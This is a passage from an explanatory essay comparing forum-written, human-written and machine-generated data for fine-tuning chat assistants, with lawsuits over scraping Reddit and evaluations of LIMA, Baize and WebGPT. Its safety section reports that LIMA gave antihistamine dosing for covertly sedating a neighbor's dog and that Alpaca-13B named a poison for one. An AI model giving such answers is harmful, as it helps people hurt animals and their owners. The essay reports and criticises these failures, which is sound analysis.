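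*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook that still teaches LIMA's approach, argues that fewer but more diverse examples reduce the risk of biases from unbalanced pairs. This is plausible for subject matter, since temperature sampling prevents one topic from dominating. It is much less obvious for prejudice because, as with Open Assistant's volunteers, a wider range of topics doesn't change who is writing. LIMA's evaluation didn't test for social or political bias, so it provides no evidence either way.

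*ABC Align* (2024), a project at Australia's public broadcaster, adopted LIMA's idea of a small, high-quality dataset but rejected its sources. It acknowledged that data from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit could be valuable in academic work, but found the data harder to justify for a public service. The project instead built its examples around the broadcaster's AI principles. An organization accountable to the public for what its assistant says may reasonably want more control than a vote threshold provides.

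### The gaps that forums leave

LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges, and in six out of ten test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set. They wrote ten themselves and adapted the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment chains, which they edited to sound like an assistant. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46.

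This suggests that a developer can fill a gap with little effort once someone has noticed it. Raw forum discussion was not enough, though, since the researchers had to rewrite the comments before using them. In another of their experiments, the model's ability to produce text with a complex structure could depend on as few as six examples. When the training set is this small, one researcher's oversight can leave the assistant without a skill.

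Safety was a more worrying gap. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included only 13 refusals to cover every kind of dangerous request. The researchers tested the model on 30 potentially sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe, but only six of its ten responses to prompts with malicious intent. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, for instance, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied.

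In one published example, a user asked LIMA what they could slip into the food of a neighbor's noisy dog that would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines. Its answer began "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", as a helpful forum poster might write. The Stack Exchange filter had removed first-person answers to avoid this kind of phrasing. The model could have learned it in pretraining, which included far more web text than any fine-tuning set, and fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples did not suppress it.

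*MetaAI* argued that even the 80% figure means little, because the researchers wrote most of the test prompts themselves and never gave the same prompts to Claude, Bard or GPT-4. A team that isn't especially good at provoking bad behavior will find its own model fairly safe. The post added that developers use human feedback largely to make models safe and consistent, which a test of average preference hardly measures. Zhou and colleagues conceded part of this point, writing that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample often led to a weak response. They also admitted that building such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up, which weakens the appeal of an approach meant to use writing that already exists.

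### Chinese forums, one at a time

LIMA mixed its sources, so it can't show which of them was responsible for its success. For *COIG-CQIA*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 45,173 Chinese prompt-response pairs from social media, forums, encyclopedias, examinations and existing datasets, then fine-tuned models on one source at a time to compare the sources.

They began with 10 million answers from Zhihu, a general question-and-answer site similar to Quora. Requiring more than 50 upvotes left 2 million, and removing those with sensitive or potentially harmful keywords left 100,000. GPT-4 then rated these from 1 to 10, and about 8,000 scored above 8. Human reviewers chose the best 5,600, although the paper's inventory lists 8,837 Zhihu pairs. By either count, fewer than one answer in a thousand was kept. For SegmentFault, a programming site like Stack Overflow, the team took answers that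 the person asking had accepted and that had at least five upvotes. It excluded anything posted before about 2018 because programming advice goes out of date, a problem that LIMA's rules did not address.

GPT-4o graded the resulting models on about 200 varied tasks. The table gives average scores for two of these models, Qwen2-7B, which its developer trained to handle Chinese, and LLaMA-2-13B, which was trained mostly on English.

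| Training source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba, a forum for riddles and wordplay | 240 | GPT-4 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Two datasets on human values | 1,007 | Largely experts | 72.8 | 39.9 |
| Zhihu | 8,837 | Forum users | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| SegmentFault | 458 | Forum users | 58.6 | 24.3 |
| Douban, a site for reviews of books and films | 3,132 | Site users | 47.0 | 22.2 |
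| Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle platform | 1,508 | Site users | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| wikiHow in Chinese | 1,876 | Site contributors | 30.2 | 18.6 |

Ruozhiba's winning score does little to support the use of forum answers, because only the thread titles, which were jokes and logical traps, came from the forum. Human reviewers identified the trap in each title and then prompted GPT-4 repeatedly until it gave a correct answer. Bai and colleagues suggested that the titles had exercised the models' reasoning. A simpler explanation for the high score is that the models learned from GPT-4's answers and were then graded by a related model, GPT-4o.

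Zhihu and SegmentFault are better evidence. Answers that people had written for one another on these sites improved Qwen2-7B by 10 and 5 points. Data from Douban, Xiaohongshu and wikiHow made it worse, despite the paper's statement that all the fine-tuned models improved significantly. Sites where people go to solve problems seem to supply better examples than sites where they express themselves. This fits the experience of Zhou and colleagues, who could filter Stack Exchange automatically but had to search Reddit by hand. The comparison is rough because the sources differ greatly in size and Bai and colleagues turned them into different tasks. Much of the Douban material, for example, taught models to write reviews.

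LLaMA-2-13B improved with every source, including the poor ones. It scored only 6.9 without fine-tuning, so almost any examples of answering in Chinese would have helped. Qwen2-7B was already fairly good at this, so bad examples could harm it more. Today's base models are stronger still, and fine-tuning one on mediocre forum posts may well make it worse.

The safety results were less dramatic. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, a third model, Yi-6B, scored between 75.8 and 78.0 after training on Zhihu, Douban, Xiaohongshu or SegmentFault. It scored 79.1 with the values datasets and 81.7 with the whole collection. Bai and colleagues thought the open nature of social media might explain the lower scores, but training on encyclopedia articles also led to a score of 75.8. They gave no score for Yi-6B without fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether forum answers reduced its safety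 or failed to increase it.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found that quantity mattered. Yi-6B improved until it had about 24,000 examples, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model kept improving up to the full collection. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues added answers only from Stack Exchange, while Bai and colleagues' Chinese collection combined exams, encyclopedias and forums, so a larger sample could include more kinds of rare task.

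People also compared a version of Yi-6B, trained on a balanced subset of the collection, with five Chinese chat models. Bai and colleagues reported that more than 60% of its responses were better than or tied with those of its rivals. Counting ties this way is generous, and *MetaAI* criticized the same practice. Careful selection from public sources had produced a respectable assistant, but Yi-6B-Chat, the version tuned by the model's own developer, was better, winning 33.5% of their comparisons and losing 17%.

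### Permission to use the answers

Developers may not have the right to train on a forum answer, even an excellent one. The question is easier for Stack Exchange, whose users publish their posts under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, as long as they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. Training fits these conditions badly, because an assistant's reply doesn't name the people whose posts shaped it, and it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. With a small selection, a developer could at least give credit by listing every author on a single web page, even for 400 answers.

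Reddit's terms are stricter. The company does not allow commercial use of its content without an express agreement, according to SDNY Blog. It has such agreements with Google and OpenAI, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), and it has sued companies that it accuses of taking content without one.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had collected users' posts to train Claude. It made five claims under state law, including breach of contract and unfair competition, and none under copyright law. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the lawyer Vivek Jayaram suggested that Reddit had avoided copyright law because its case would have been harder to prove there. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court and argued that it was in substance a copyright dispute.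 Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect equivalent rights, unless a claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind.

In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson rejected Anthropic's argument and sent the case back to the state court. She held that Reddit's complaint went beyond copying, because it also concerned how the bots gained access and whether they broke Reddit's user agreement. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) adds that Reddit accused Anthropic of publicly promising to respect robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid, and then ignoring it. This matters in practice because fair use, the defense that has helped AI companies in cases about books, applies to copyright and not to contracts, as explained in Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026).

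The order decided only which court should hear the case. Rijo points out that its language rests on Reddit's allegations, even where it sounds like a verdict, as in a statement that the user agreement binds Anthropic. When he wrote in September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain".

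Reddit's other suit, which it filed in New York in October 2025, concerns text that a model looks up when a user asks something, rather than text used for fine-tuning. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, a company that sells access to search results, evaded Google's system for blocking bots and copied extracts from Reddit posts. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, allegedly used SerpApi's tool to find material for its answers. The suit also matters to anyone who collects training data, because the same tools could gather posts for that purpose.

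The New York court let most of the case proceed in a ruling that internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* dates to July 31, 2026. Reddit's main claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works. The court accepted that a system that admits human visitors and blocks bots could be such a barrier. Like the California order, this ruling was preliminary, and it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

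The two courts disagreed about whether getting around technical safeguards was an extra element that took state-law claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition outside copyright. Judge Thompson thought it was, but the New York court disagreed and dismissed those two claims. Until higher courts settle the question, the legal risk of using Reddit posts will depend partly on where the company sues.

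In December 2025, another New York judge ruled in a publisher's case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt does not violate the DMCA's rules on bypassing barriers, according to Barry Sookman (2025). At least under that statute, a request to bots such as robots.txt seems to have less legal force than a test they must defeat.

Critics think Reddit should not charge for the posts at all. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that users hold the copyright in what they write, and regards suits of this kind as attempts to charge for access to the open web. The New York court partly answered this by noting that Reddit had itself written tens of thousands of posts and comments. It also took seriously the interests of users who delete what they have written. People discuss addiction, fertility and trauma on Reddit partly because they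 can remove a post later, but deleting it does not remove copies from other companies' databases.

Neither the lawsuits nor the licensing deals give forum users much say in how their posts are used. Someone who wrote about grief or a software bug in 2014 did not agree to have the post used to train an assistant, and a license between Reddit and Google doesn't involve asking them now. A developer who followed the LIMA recipe could ask permission, because it needs posts from at most 550 forum authors, although many of them would have pseudonymous accounts that nobody has logged into for years.

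## The case for machine-generated conversations

A developer who has a language model write the answers doesn't need permission from the people who answered on a forum. The answers also suit a chat assistant better, because they address the user directly and make sense without the rest of a thread. The model can also write the refusals and long conversations that forums lack, for a tiny fraction of what a hired writer would charge.

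Supporters of machine-generated conversations disagree about how much people should contribute. Some projects let a model write both the questions and the answers. Others take the questions from people or have a model turn existing web text into prompt-response pairs.

### Generating the questions as well as the answers

Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, multiplies a small pool of sample tasks that people have written. In outline, it repeats four steps:

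1. A program picks several tasks from the pool and gives them to a language model as examples.
2. The model writes new tasks of the same kind.
3. The model answers its own tasks.
4. The program throws out faulty tasks and near-copies of existing ones. It adds the rest to the pool, where they can serve as examples in later rounds.

The best-known model built this way is *Alpaca* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 examples. To save money, they requested 20 new instructions at a time and generated one worked example for each, where Self-Instruct had generated two or three. According to the notes published with the code, the data cost less than $500. Futurism put the cost of the whole model at $600, and later added that Stanford had taken the project down, partly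 because Alpaca produced misinformation.

Alpaca's developers had warned that it lacked adequate safety measures. Xu and colleagues asked a larger version, Alpaca-13B, which poison to use on a neighbor's annoying dog, a question similar to one LIMA answered badly. Alpaca-13B named one. ChatGPT refused, and so did its student Baize, although Xu and colleagues had also instructed Baize to decline unethical requests. One question is weak evidence, but a student can learn refusals from its teacher only if some of the training prompts call for them.

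Magpie, a more recent method, needs no sample tasks. It relies on the markers that surrounded each message during the model's fine-tuning. A developer normally puts the user's message after the marker that opens the user's turn. With Magpie, the developer supplies only the marker, and the model continues with a message a user might plausibly write. The developer then submits this message in the usual way and records the answer. With random sampling, the same marker yields hundreds of thousands of different prompts.

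Magpie's datasets gave the best results of any public instruction data at the time, according to Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. But a model generates Magpie's prompts by predicting what users would ask, so the questions don't come from anyone who wanted an answer, and they are likely to miss requests that the model's own training covered poorly. Methods that generate new examples from samples have a related problem. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data* that the new examples often resemble the samples and lack variety.

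### Baize and the forum questions

Xu and colleagues took their questions from people instead. They used about 55,000 seed questions from Quora and about as many from Stack Overflow, and had ChatGPT write both sides of a whole conversation about each in one go. In their instructions, the human asks related questions and stops when there is nothing more to ask, while the assistant "tries not to ask questions".

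This produced 111,500 conversations for about $100. They contained more than 400,000 answers, an average of between three and four per conversation. If an expert charged a hypothetical $20 per answer, the same $100 would pay for five answers.

The sample conversation about the faulty Google Play account, which Xu and colleagues did not select for its quality, started from a Quora question. The assistant first suggests checking the internet connection, clearing the app's cache and data, and reinstalling the app if that fails. The user asks how to clear the cache and data, and the assistant lists the menus to open. The user then asks whether this will delete anything, and the assistant explains that purchases and downloaded apps are safe, though some settings may disappear. Finally, the user asks what to do if clearing the cache doesn't work, and the assistant recommends reinstalling the app,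 this time with directions.

The conversation is orderly, and the worry about losing data is realistic. But the user never tries anything. A real person might come back with an error message, or turn out to be signed in to the wrong account. Here the user asks only questions the assistant can easily answer, which is unsurprising when one model writes both parts. The rule against the assistant asking questions also leaves few examples of it clarifying a request.

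Xu and colleagues noticed a different fault, that ChatGPT gave shorter answers when it wrote a whole transcript at once than when it answered a single question. For the next version, Baize v1.5, they kept the simulated user's messages but had ChatGPT write each of the assistant's answers separately. The average message became about four times as long in the Quora conversations and twice as long in those from Stack Overflow. This cost more because ChatGPT had to process the earlier part of the conversation again for every answer. Some of the simulated user's follow-up questions may also not fit the new answers, since they were written in response to the old, shorter ones.

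Xu and colleagues then had Baize v1.5 write four answers to each of the Quora prompts, had ChatGPT rank them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and fine-tuned Baize again on the top-ranked answers. They called this self-distillation with feedback and reported that it was three times as fast as the usual reinforcement learning. It serves a similar purpose to the human rankings in InstructGPT, but without people or a separate preference model.

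GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter Baize v2 above the Vicuna model of the same size, and the 13-billion-parameter version level with its counterpart. On four standard benchmarks, the larger Baize averaged 53.8, compared with 51.8 for the LLaMA model it started from. The whole improvement came from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, while the changes on the other three tests roughly cancelled out. Training on ChatGPT's conversations seems to have helped Baize avoid some common falsehoods without making it much better at anything else these tests measure.

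Developers can also use this method to train a specialist model by choosing seed questions from one field. Xu and colleagues generated another 47,000 conversations from a collection of medical questions and used them to train a healthcare version of Baize. A healthcare practitioner helped test it and approved of its answers. This result is encouraging, but the test was informal and provides far less evidence than would be needed before giving the model to patients.

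### Who should write the questions

Xu and colleagues never tested whether questions from real people made better seeds than invented ones. Ma and colleagues tested the value of human questions more directly, using prompts from chatbot users instead of forum posts. They started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots. They excluded conversations flagged as toxic, took the first user message from each of the rest, and removed duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts.

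They discarded the chatbots' original answers and generated new ones with two newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They chose open-weight models partly for legal reasons, since companies that own proprietary models restrict the use of their output for developing other models. A developer who trains on a commercial model's output to avoid Reddit's terms may therefore be restricted by the model owner's terms.

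Ma and colleagues then trained models on either these pairs or Magpie's, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Their most informative comparisons used the same teacher model and number of examples, so the main difference was the source of the prompts. With 49,052 answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the student model Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.20 after training on people's prompts and 5.61 after training on Magpie's. With 200,000 answers from Gemma-2-27B, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

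Both gaps are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, but part of the advantage may have come from having so many pairs to choose from. Ma and colleagues had more than 450,000 pairs for each teacher and used a model to pick the highest-scoring ones, keeping only about the best 11% in the first comparison.

They also trained four student models on the full set with Llama-3.1-405B's answers. The next table compares them with models trained on the strongest Magpie dataset, which had about 150,000 fewer examples and used a smaller teacher model from the same family.

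| Student model | People's prompts, overall | Magpie, overall | People's prompts, second answer | Magpie, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.82 | 6.40 | 6.02 | 5.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.79 | 6.47 | 6.13 | 5.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.10 | 5.61 | 6.47 | 4.82 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.49 | 6.85 | 5.39 | 6.50 |

People's prompts did not give the better overall result on OLMo-2-13B. The model trained on them scored higher on the first answer, 7.50 compared with 7.16, but much lower on the second. Ma and colleagues note that their own data contained only single exchanges, while this Magpie dataset contained longer conversations. This is a reasonable but incomplete explanation, because the other three student models had the same disadvantage and still did better on the second answer.

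The answers had the largest effect in the study. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same chatbot users' prompts with the original answers from 2023, the model scored 4.10. Choosing the best answer when there were several raised the score to 4.15, and replacing the answers with those of Llama-3.1-405B raised it to 6.82. Some of the old answers came from GPT and Claude models that were among the best at the time. The human questions were still useful, but the machine answers went out of date within about a year. A developer can replace them cheaply whenever a stronger teacher model is released.

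These prompts came from people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. Forum users, by contrast, explain their problem to strangers, mention what they have already tried and sometimes wait days for a reply. Their questions may be richer as a result, or they may suit a chatbot less well. The experiment doesn't show which, and it didn't include any human answers.

Ma and colleagues showed how easily a developer can reuse questions in another language. They machine-translated the English prompts into Japanese and generated new answers. On a Japanese version of MT-Bench, four of the five student models scored higher than the versions tuned by their own developers. But the translated questions still reflected what people had asked in English. The student models did well at writing, role play and science, and noticeably worse on subjects such as Japanese history and manners, where further pretraining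 on Japanese text improved their results. Prompts from Japanese users might have covered those subjects better, though they couldn't supply knowledge that the teacher model lacked.

### Building pairs from web documents

A teacher model that answers from memory can make things up. One way to reduce the risk is to take the answer from something a person has already written. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, did this on an enormous scale:

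1. They collected about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources. Stack Exchange supplied 10.6 million and Reddit 7.47 million, and most of the rest came from web searches and chatbot logs.
2. After removing harmful queries and overlaps with benchmarks, they used a small model to turn about 18 million of them into templates. It replaced each specific detail with a description of what belongs there, so a question about one disease became a question about any medical condition.
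3. For each web document, a search by meaning found six templates that the document could both complete and answer.
4. Another small model filled in the blanks and assembled an answer, copying at least 80% of it from the document.
5. A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or 5.

The method produced more than a billion pairs. In one published example, the document is a message to a mailing list for people with insulin pumps, in which a woman explains why she won't be flossing several times a day. She quotes another member, who had told her that diabetes often goes with gum disease and a dry mouth. The matching template is a question about the effects of a medical condition. In the finished pair, the question is what effects diabetes has, and the answer is the quoted remark, including its spelling mistakes.

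Almost every word of that answer came from a person, so the model could invent little. But that person was talking about teeth, so as a reply to a general question about diabetes, the answer leaves out the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. Copying protects against fabrication but doesn't make an answer complete, and it brings back the copyright questions that a developer might have hoped to avoid by using a model.

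Forum users wrote around four fifths of the queries that Patel and colleagues collected, but their share of the finished prompts was much smaller. When the team applied the method to a large set of web documents, about half of the prompts came from templates based on Google search questions and 27% from Reddit. Stack Exchange, the largest source of the original queries, supplied at most 1%. A likely reason is that its questions are very specific. Few web pages explain, for example, why one version of a program fails on one kind of printer, and the team found that complicated templates were hard to match with a document.

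They used the pairs for pretraining, so their results don't directly concern supervised fine-tuning. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, either on web documents or on the same number of tokens of pairs made from those documents. With 300 billion tokens, the model trained on web documents scored 24.0% on MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from several academic tests, and the model trained on pairs scored 33.0%. With 23 billion tokens, the scores were 17.8% and 31.7%.

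A model trained only on questions and answers has an advantage when the test consists of questions, so it is fairer to compare it with other methods that turn documents into questions and answers. The best of these scored 27.1% on the larger set. Patel and colleagues attribute their lead to the variety of real users' queries, the copied answers and the final filtering. They tested the filtering separately and found that it helped. They didn't test replacing the human queries with invented ones, so the contribution of the queries remains uncertain.

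In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used web pages to generate questions. They first gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven existing datasets and narrowed them down to 29,000 challenging prompts. For each prompt, they found a related web page and had a model describe who might have asked the question and why. They then reversed the process by giving a model a new web page and having it describe a possible reader, explain why that person might need help, and write the person's request. From an article about testing thyroid samples for mutations, for example, the model wrote a request from a fictional medical researcher who was developing a diagnostic tool and wanted to know how to design it.

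The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million examples. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the web pages mattered by also generating prompts from sample questions alone, much as Alpaca's developers had done. They trained Llama-3-8B on 100,000 examples of each kind. On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the version trained on SynthQuestions scored 15.6%, while the versions trained on prompts generated without web pages scored about 11%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 58.3% with web pages and at most 45.3% without them.

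The GSM8K result is useful because the answers are either right or wrong. It suggests that a model needs outside material to write varied and demanding questions, even when it has good examples to imitate. But Zhu and colleagues had deliberately included pages about mathematics and programming. When they left these out, the GSM8K score fell to 50.3%, so roughly half of the advantage on that test came from the choice of pages.

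### Rewriting what forum users said

The same technique can fix forum answers that contain good information in an unsuitable form. LIMA's filter discarded an answer if it mentioned another post or began with "I". A model could instead remove those parts and keep the solution.

*MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is probably the largest such project. The team trained a classifier on questions from quiz websites and used it to find 18 million promising documents in a huge web archive, with GPT-4 helping to choose the sites. Qwen-72B, an open model, found questions and answers in about 30% of the documents and copied them out, which gave roughly 5 million pairs. Two models then tidied up the pairs, removed unrelated material and added the reasoning where an answer gave only a result. The final collection has 10 million pairs.

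Much machine-generated training data started out on forums. The page for *WebInstructSub* (2024), the part of their data that Yue and colleagues released, lists about 2.3 million pairs. Of these, 1.8 million came from Stack Exchange's mathematics and science sites, and the rest came from Socratic, a site for homework questions.

Fine-tuning on the full collection raised Mistral-7B's average score on seven reasoning tests from 38.8 to 52.8. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its score rose from 11.2 to 36.7. Stronger base models improved less, by 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.8 for Yi-34B. These large gains from public web text don't show how much the rewriting contributed. Yue and colleagues mention only that early training on the raw documents, which were full of advertisements and menus, helped a little.

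They also compared their best 8-billion-parameter model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they said Meta had trained on 10 million human-annotated examples. Their model scored about 6 points higher on average on the reasoning tests. They called the comparison equal, but by then they had added other instruction datasets, some containing material related to two of the seven tests. The result shows that a project can do without expensive annotation, but it doesn't show that rewritten web answers are better than human demonstrations.

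Adding the missing reasoning can make a wrong forum answer more persuasive. The original answer looks like an unsupported assertion, but a model that has to explain it may produce a convincing argument for the mistake.

Reddit posts can be given the same treatment. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes using GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from selected academic subreddits into multiple-choice questions. The developers tested this material in a short training run between pretraining and fine-tuning, where it made up half of the text. Compared with a run on web text alone, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 55.6 to 58.8. Scores on two mathematics tests and on questions that require a written answer fell slightly. The model apparently learned both some facts from Reddit's comments and the multiple-choice format, but practice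 at multiple choice doesn't teach a model to write a helpful reply.

Other projects show what a rewriter has to change. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset of questions and answers from experts' email discussions. Many of the questions depended on details in earlier messages, such as what the person had already tried, so GPT-4o had to add that context to the question. *HelpBench* (2026) includes instructions for turning Reddit posts into chatbot requests, though for testing models rather than training them. The rewriter removes the title, greetings to other users and anything the poster added after reading the replies. If the post makes sense only in its subreddit, the rewriter has to add the missing context. For example, if someone complains in r/tiktok about being locked out of an account, the rewritten request must mention TikTok.

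The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives rules for rewriting existing prompt-response pairs in general. The new question must make sense alone and keep all the background in the original, and the answer must justify its conclusion and state its assumptions if several answers are possible. In *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (2026), four models revised Stack Overflow answers using the comments underneath, which the other methods don't use. Readers often point out bugs or outdated advice in these comments, so the revised answer can include corrections that the original author never made.

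The answer about Fernpad shows how rewriting a forum post can make it more useful but also misleading. A rewriter could drop Dave and the complaint about the developers, keep the advice to delete index.db and mention the exception for the portable version. But the author wrote that this "worked for me on 4.2.1", which is a report of one success. The rewriter might replace that phrase, which is awkward in an assistant's voice, with a statement that deleting the file fixes the crash. The reader would then lose the only clue about how strong the evidence was.

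A direct test would be to train one model on a set of forum answers and another on rewritten versions of the same answers, then have experts check both models for accuracy. Without such a test, the case for rewriting rests mainly on its plausibility and on gains that might have come from the extra data.

### Questions from people, answers from models

The best case for machine-generated conversations is for those in which people write the questions and a model writes the answers. People have real problems and describe them in ways that a model wouldn't invent. A strong model writes clearly, follows guidelines and is always patient with beginners. A developer can give the model a document or forum thread to work from, so that it doesn't have to rely on memory, and can regenerate the answers when a better model appears. On this view, forums remain valuable even if their answers never enter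 the training set.

The experiments support the human half of this arrangement fairly well. They support the machine half less well, because Ma and colleagues compared new machine answers with older machine answers, not with answers written by people. It is also unclear whether a student model learns more than its teacher's style, and it may inherit its teacher's faults.

Another objection is that GPT-4 or a similar model graded most of the conversations and open-ended answers in these studies, and such a judge may give higher scores to answers that sound like a model's. If it does, models trained on a teacher model's output will score well partly because they have learned that style.

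The clearest evidence concerns length. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly preferred longer answers, and that it also tended to prefer whichever answer came first. They considered human evaluation more reliable, though slower and more expensive. AlpacaEval now offers a corrected score, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as those of its opponent. Zhu and colleagues reported both versions for models trained on 100,000 examples from SynthQuestions or from OpenHermes 2.5, an older synthetic dataset:

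| Student model | Training data | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynthQuestions | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | OpenHermes 2.5 | 13.2% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SynthQuestions | 22.2% | 24.3% |

SynthQuestions has a large lead before the correction, but afterward it leads by only about one point with the smaller model and has no lead with the larger one. The average message in SynthQuestions is more than twice as long as in OpenHermes 2.5, so the models trained on it had probably learned to write at length.

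Another of their results suggests that a judge's scores can be misleading. After a further round of training on ranked answers, a student with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval's uncorrected measure than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the much larger model that had helped generate its data. But on Arena Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, the student won 24.8% of its comparisons and the larger model won 44.5%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that difficult tasks may still require a larger model. Style may also have more influence on which answer wins when the prompts are easy.

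A preference for a model's tone, structure or habitual phrases would be harder to detect than a preference for length, which is easy to measure and correct. Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on several existing collections of conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, its length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 4.5% after training on the Open Assistant volunteers' conversations and 14.6% after training on WildChat, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers. The gap doesn't prove that GPT-4 favored answers like its own, because WildChat is also much larger and its answers may well be better, but the scores can't be used to separate the effect of quality from that of similarity to GPT-4's writing.

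The rankings from these benchmarks usually agree well with those of human judges, which is reassuring when all the chatbots being compared were trained in similar ways. It is less reassuring when one was trained on human writing and another on the output of a model related to the benchmark's judge model. A small bias toward the second chatbot could then decide which ranks higher without lowering the overall agreement much.

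The objection affects some of the evidence more than the rest. In the closest comparisons by Ma and colleagues, the same teacher wrote the answers for both students, so a preference for that teacher's style would have helped both. The advantage of human questions largely remains. Mathematics tests with a single correct answer also avoid most of the problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.2% on MATH after training on SynthQuestions and 35.5% after training on an equally large sample of the pairs that Yue and colleagues extracted from the web.

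The claim that models write better answers than people is more open to doubt, especially for practical advice, where correctness may depend on trying the solution. A judge model can't test a fix for a crash in Fernpad, so it could easily rate a polite list of general suggestions above the irritable forum post that would have solved the problem.

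## Which source gives the better answers

Several studies have asked people to compare answers to the same question from different sources. Judge models have been poor substitutes for people in this task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) describes a large collection of choices that people made between two long answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each predicted those choices correctly less than 70% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

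"Better" can mean three things in these studies. Preference is which answer a reader would rather have, and LIMA's win rates measure only that. Correctness is whether the statements in an answer are true and its advice works. Completeness is whether the answer covers everything the person needed. A one-line reply that names the right setting but doesn't explain where to find it is correct but incomplete, and many readers would prefer a longer reply that names the wrong setting.

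### WebGPT, its demonstrators and Reddit

One early project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), compared a model's answers with both human demonstrations and forum answers. The model was a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the web. Nearly all the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The model used a text-only browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The program saved each quoted passage as a reference, along with the page's title. When the model finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the saved passages.

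People used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The team also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of model answers and used most of them to train a preference model. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the preference model scored highest.

The researchers evaluated this version in two ways, counting a tie as half a win for each side:

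| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer | Written with the same browser | Highest-voted reply on ELI5 |
| Judges' instructions | Detailed criteria, as in the training comparisons | Minimal, for newly hired contractors |
| References | Shown with both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
| WebGPT preferred | 56% | 69% |

The references let judges check an answer without researching the subject themselves. Reddit answers rarely include references, so the team removed them from WebGPT's answers in the second evaluation to make those answers harder to recognize. This made the comparison fairer but gave judges few ways to spot a mistake in a fluent answer.

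WebGPT beat Reddit by more than it beat the demonstrators, which suggests that the demonstrators wrote better answers than Reddit's users. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose each source has a quality score $s$, and the probability that a judge prefers source $A$ to source $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

WebGPT's preference model uses the same relationship between scores and choices. A win rate of 56% then means a lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, and a win rate of 69% means a lead of 0.80. The demonstrators would therefore lead Reddit by 0.80 − 0.24, or 0.56, and judges would prefer their answers about 64% of the time.

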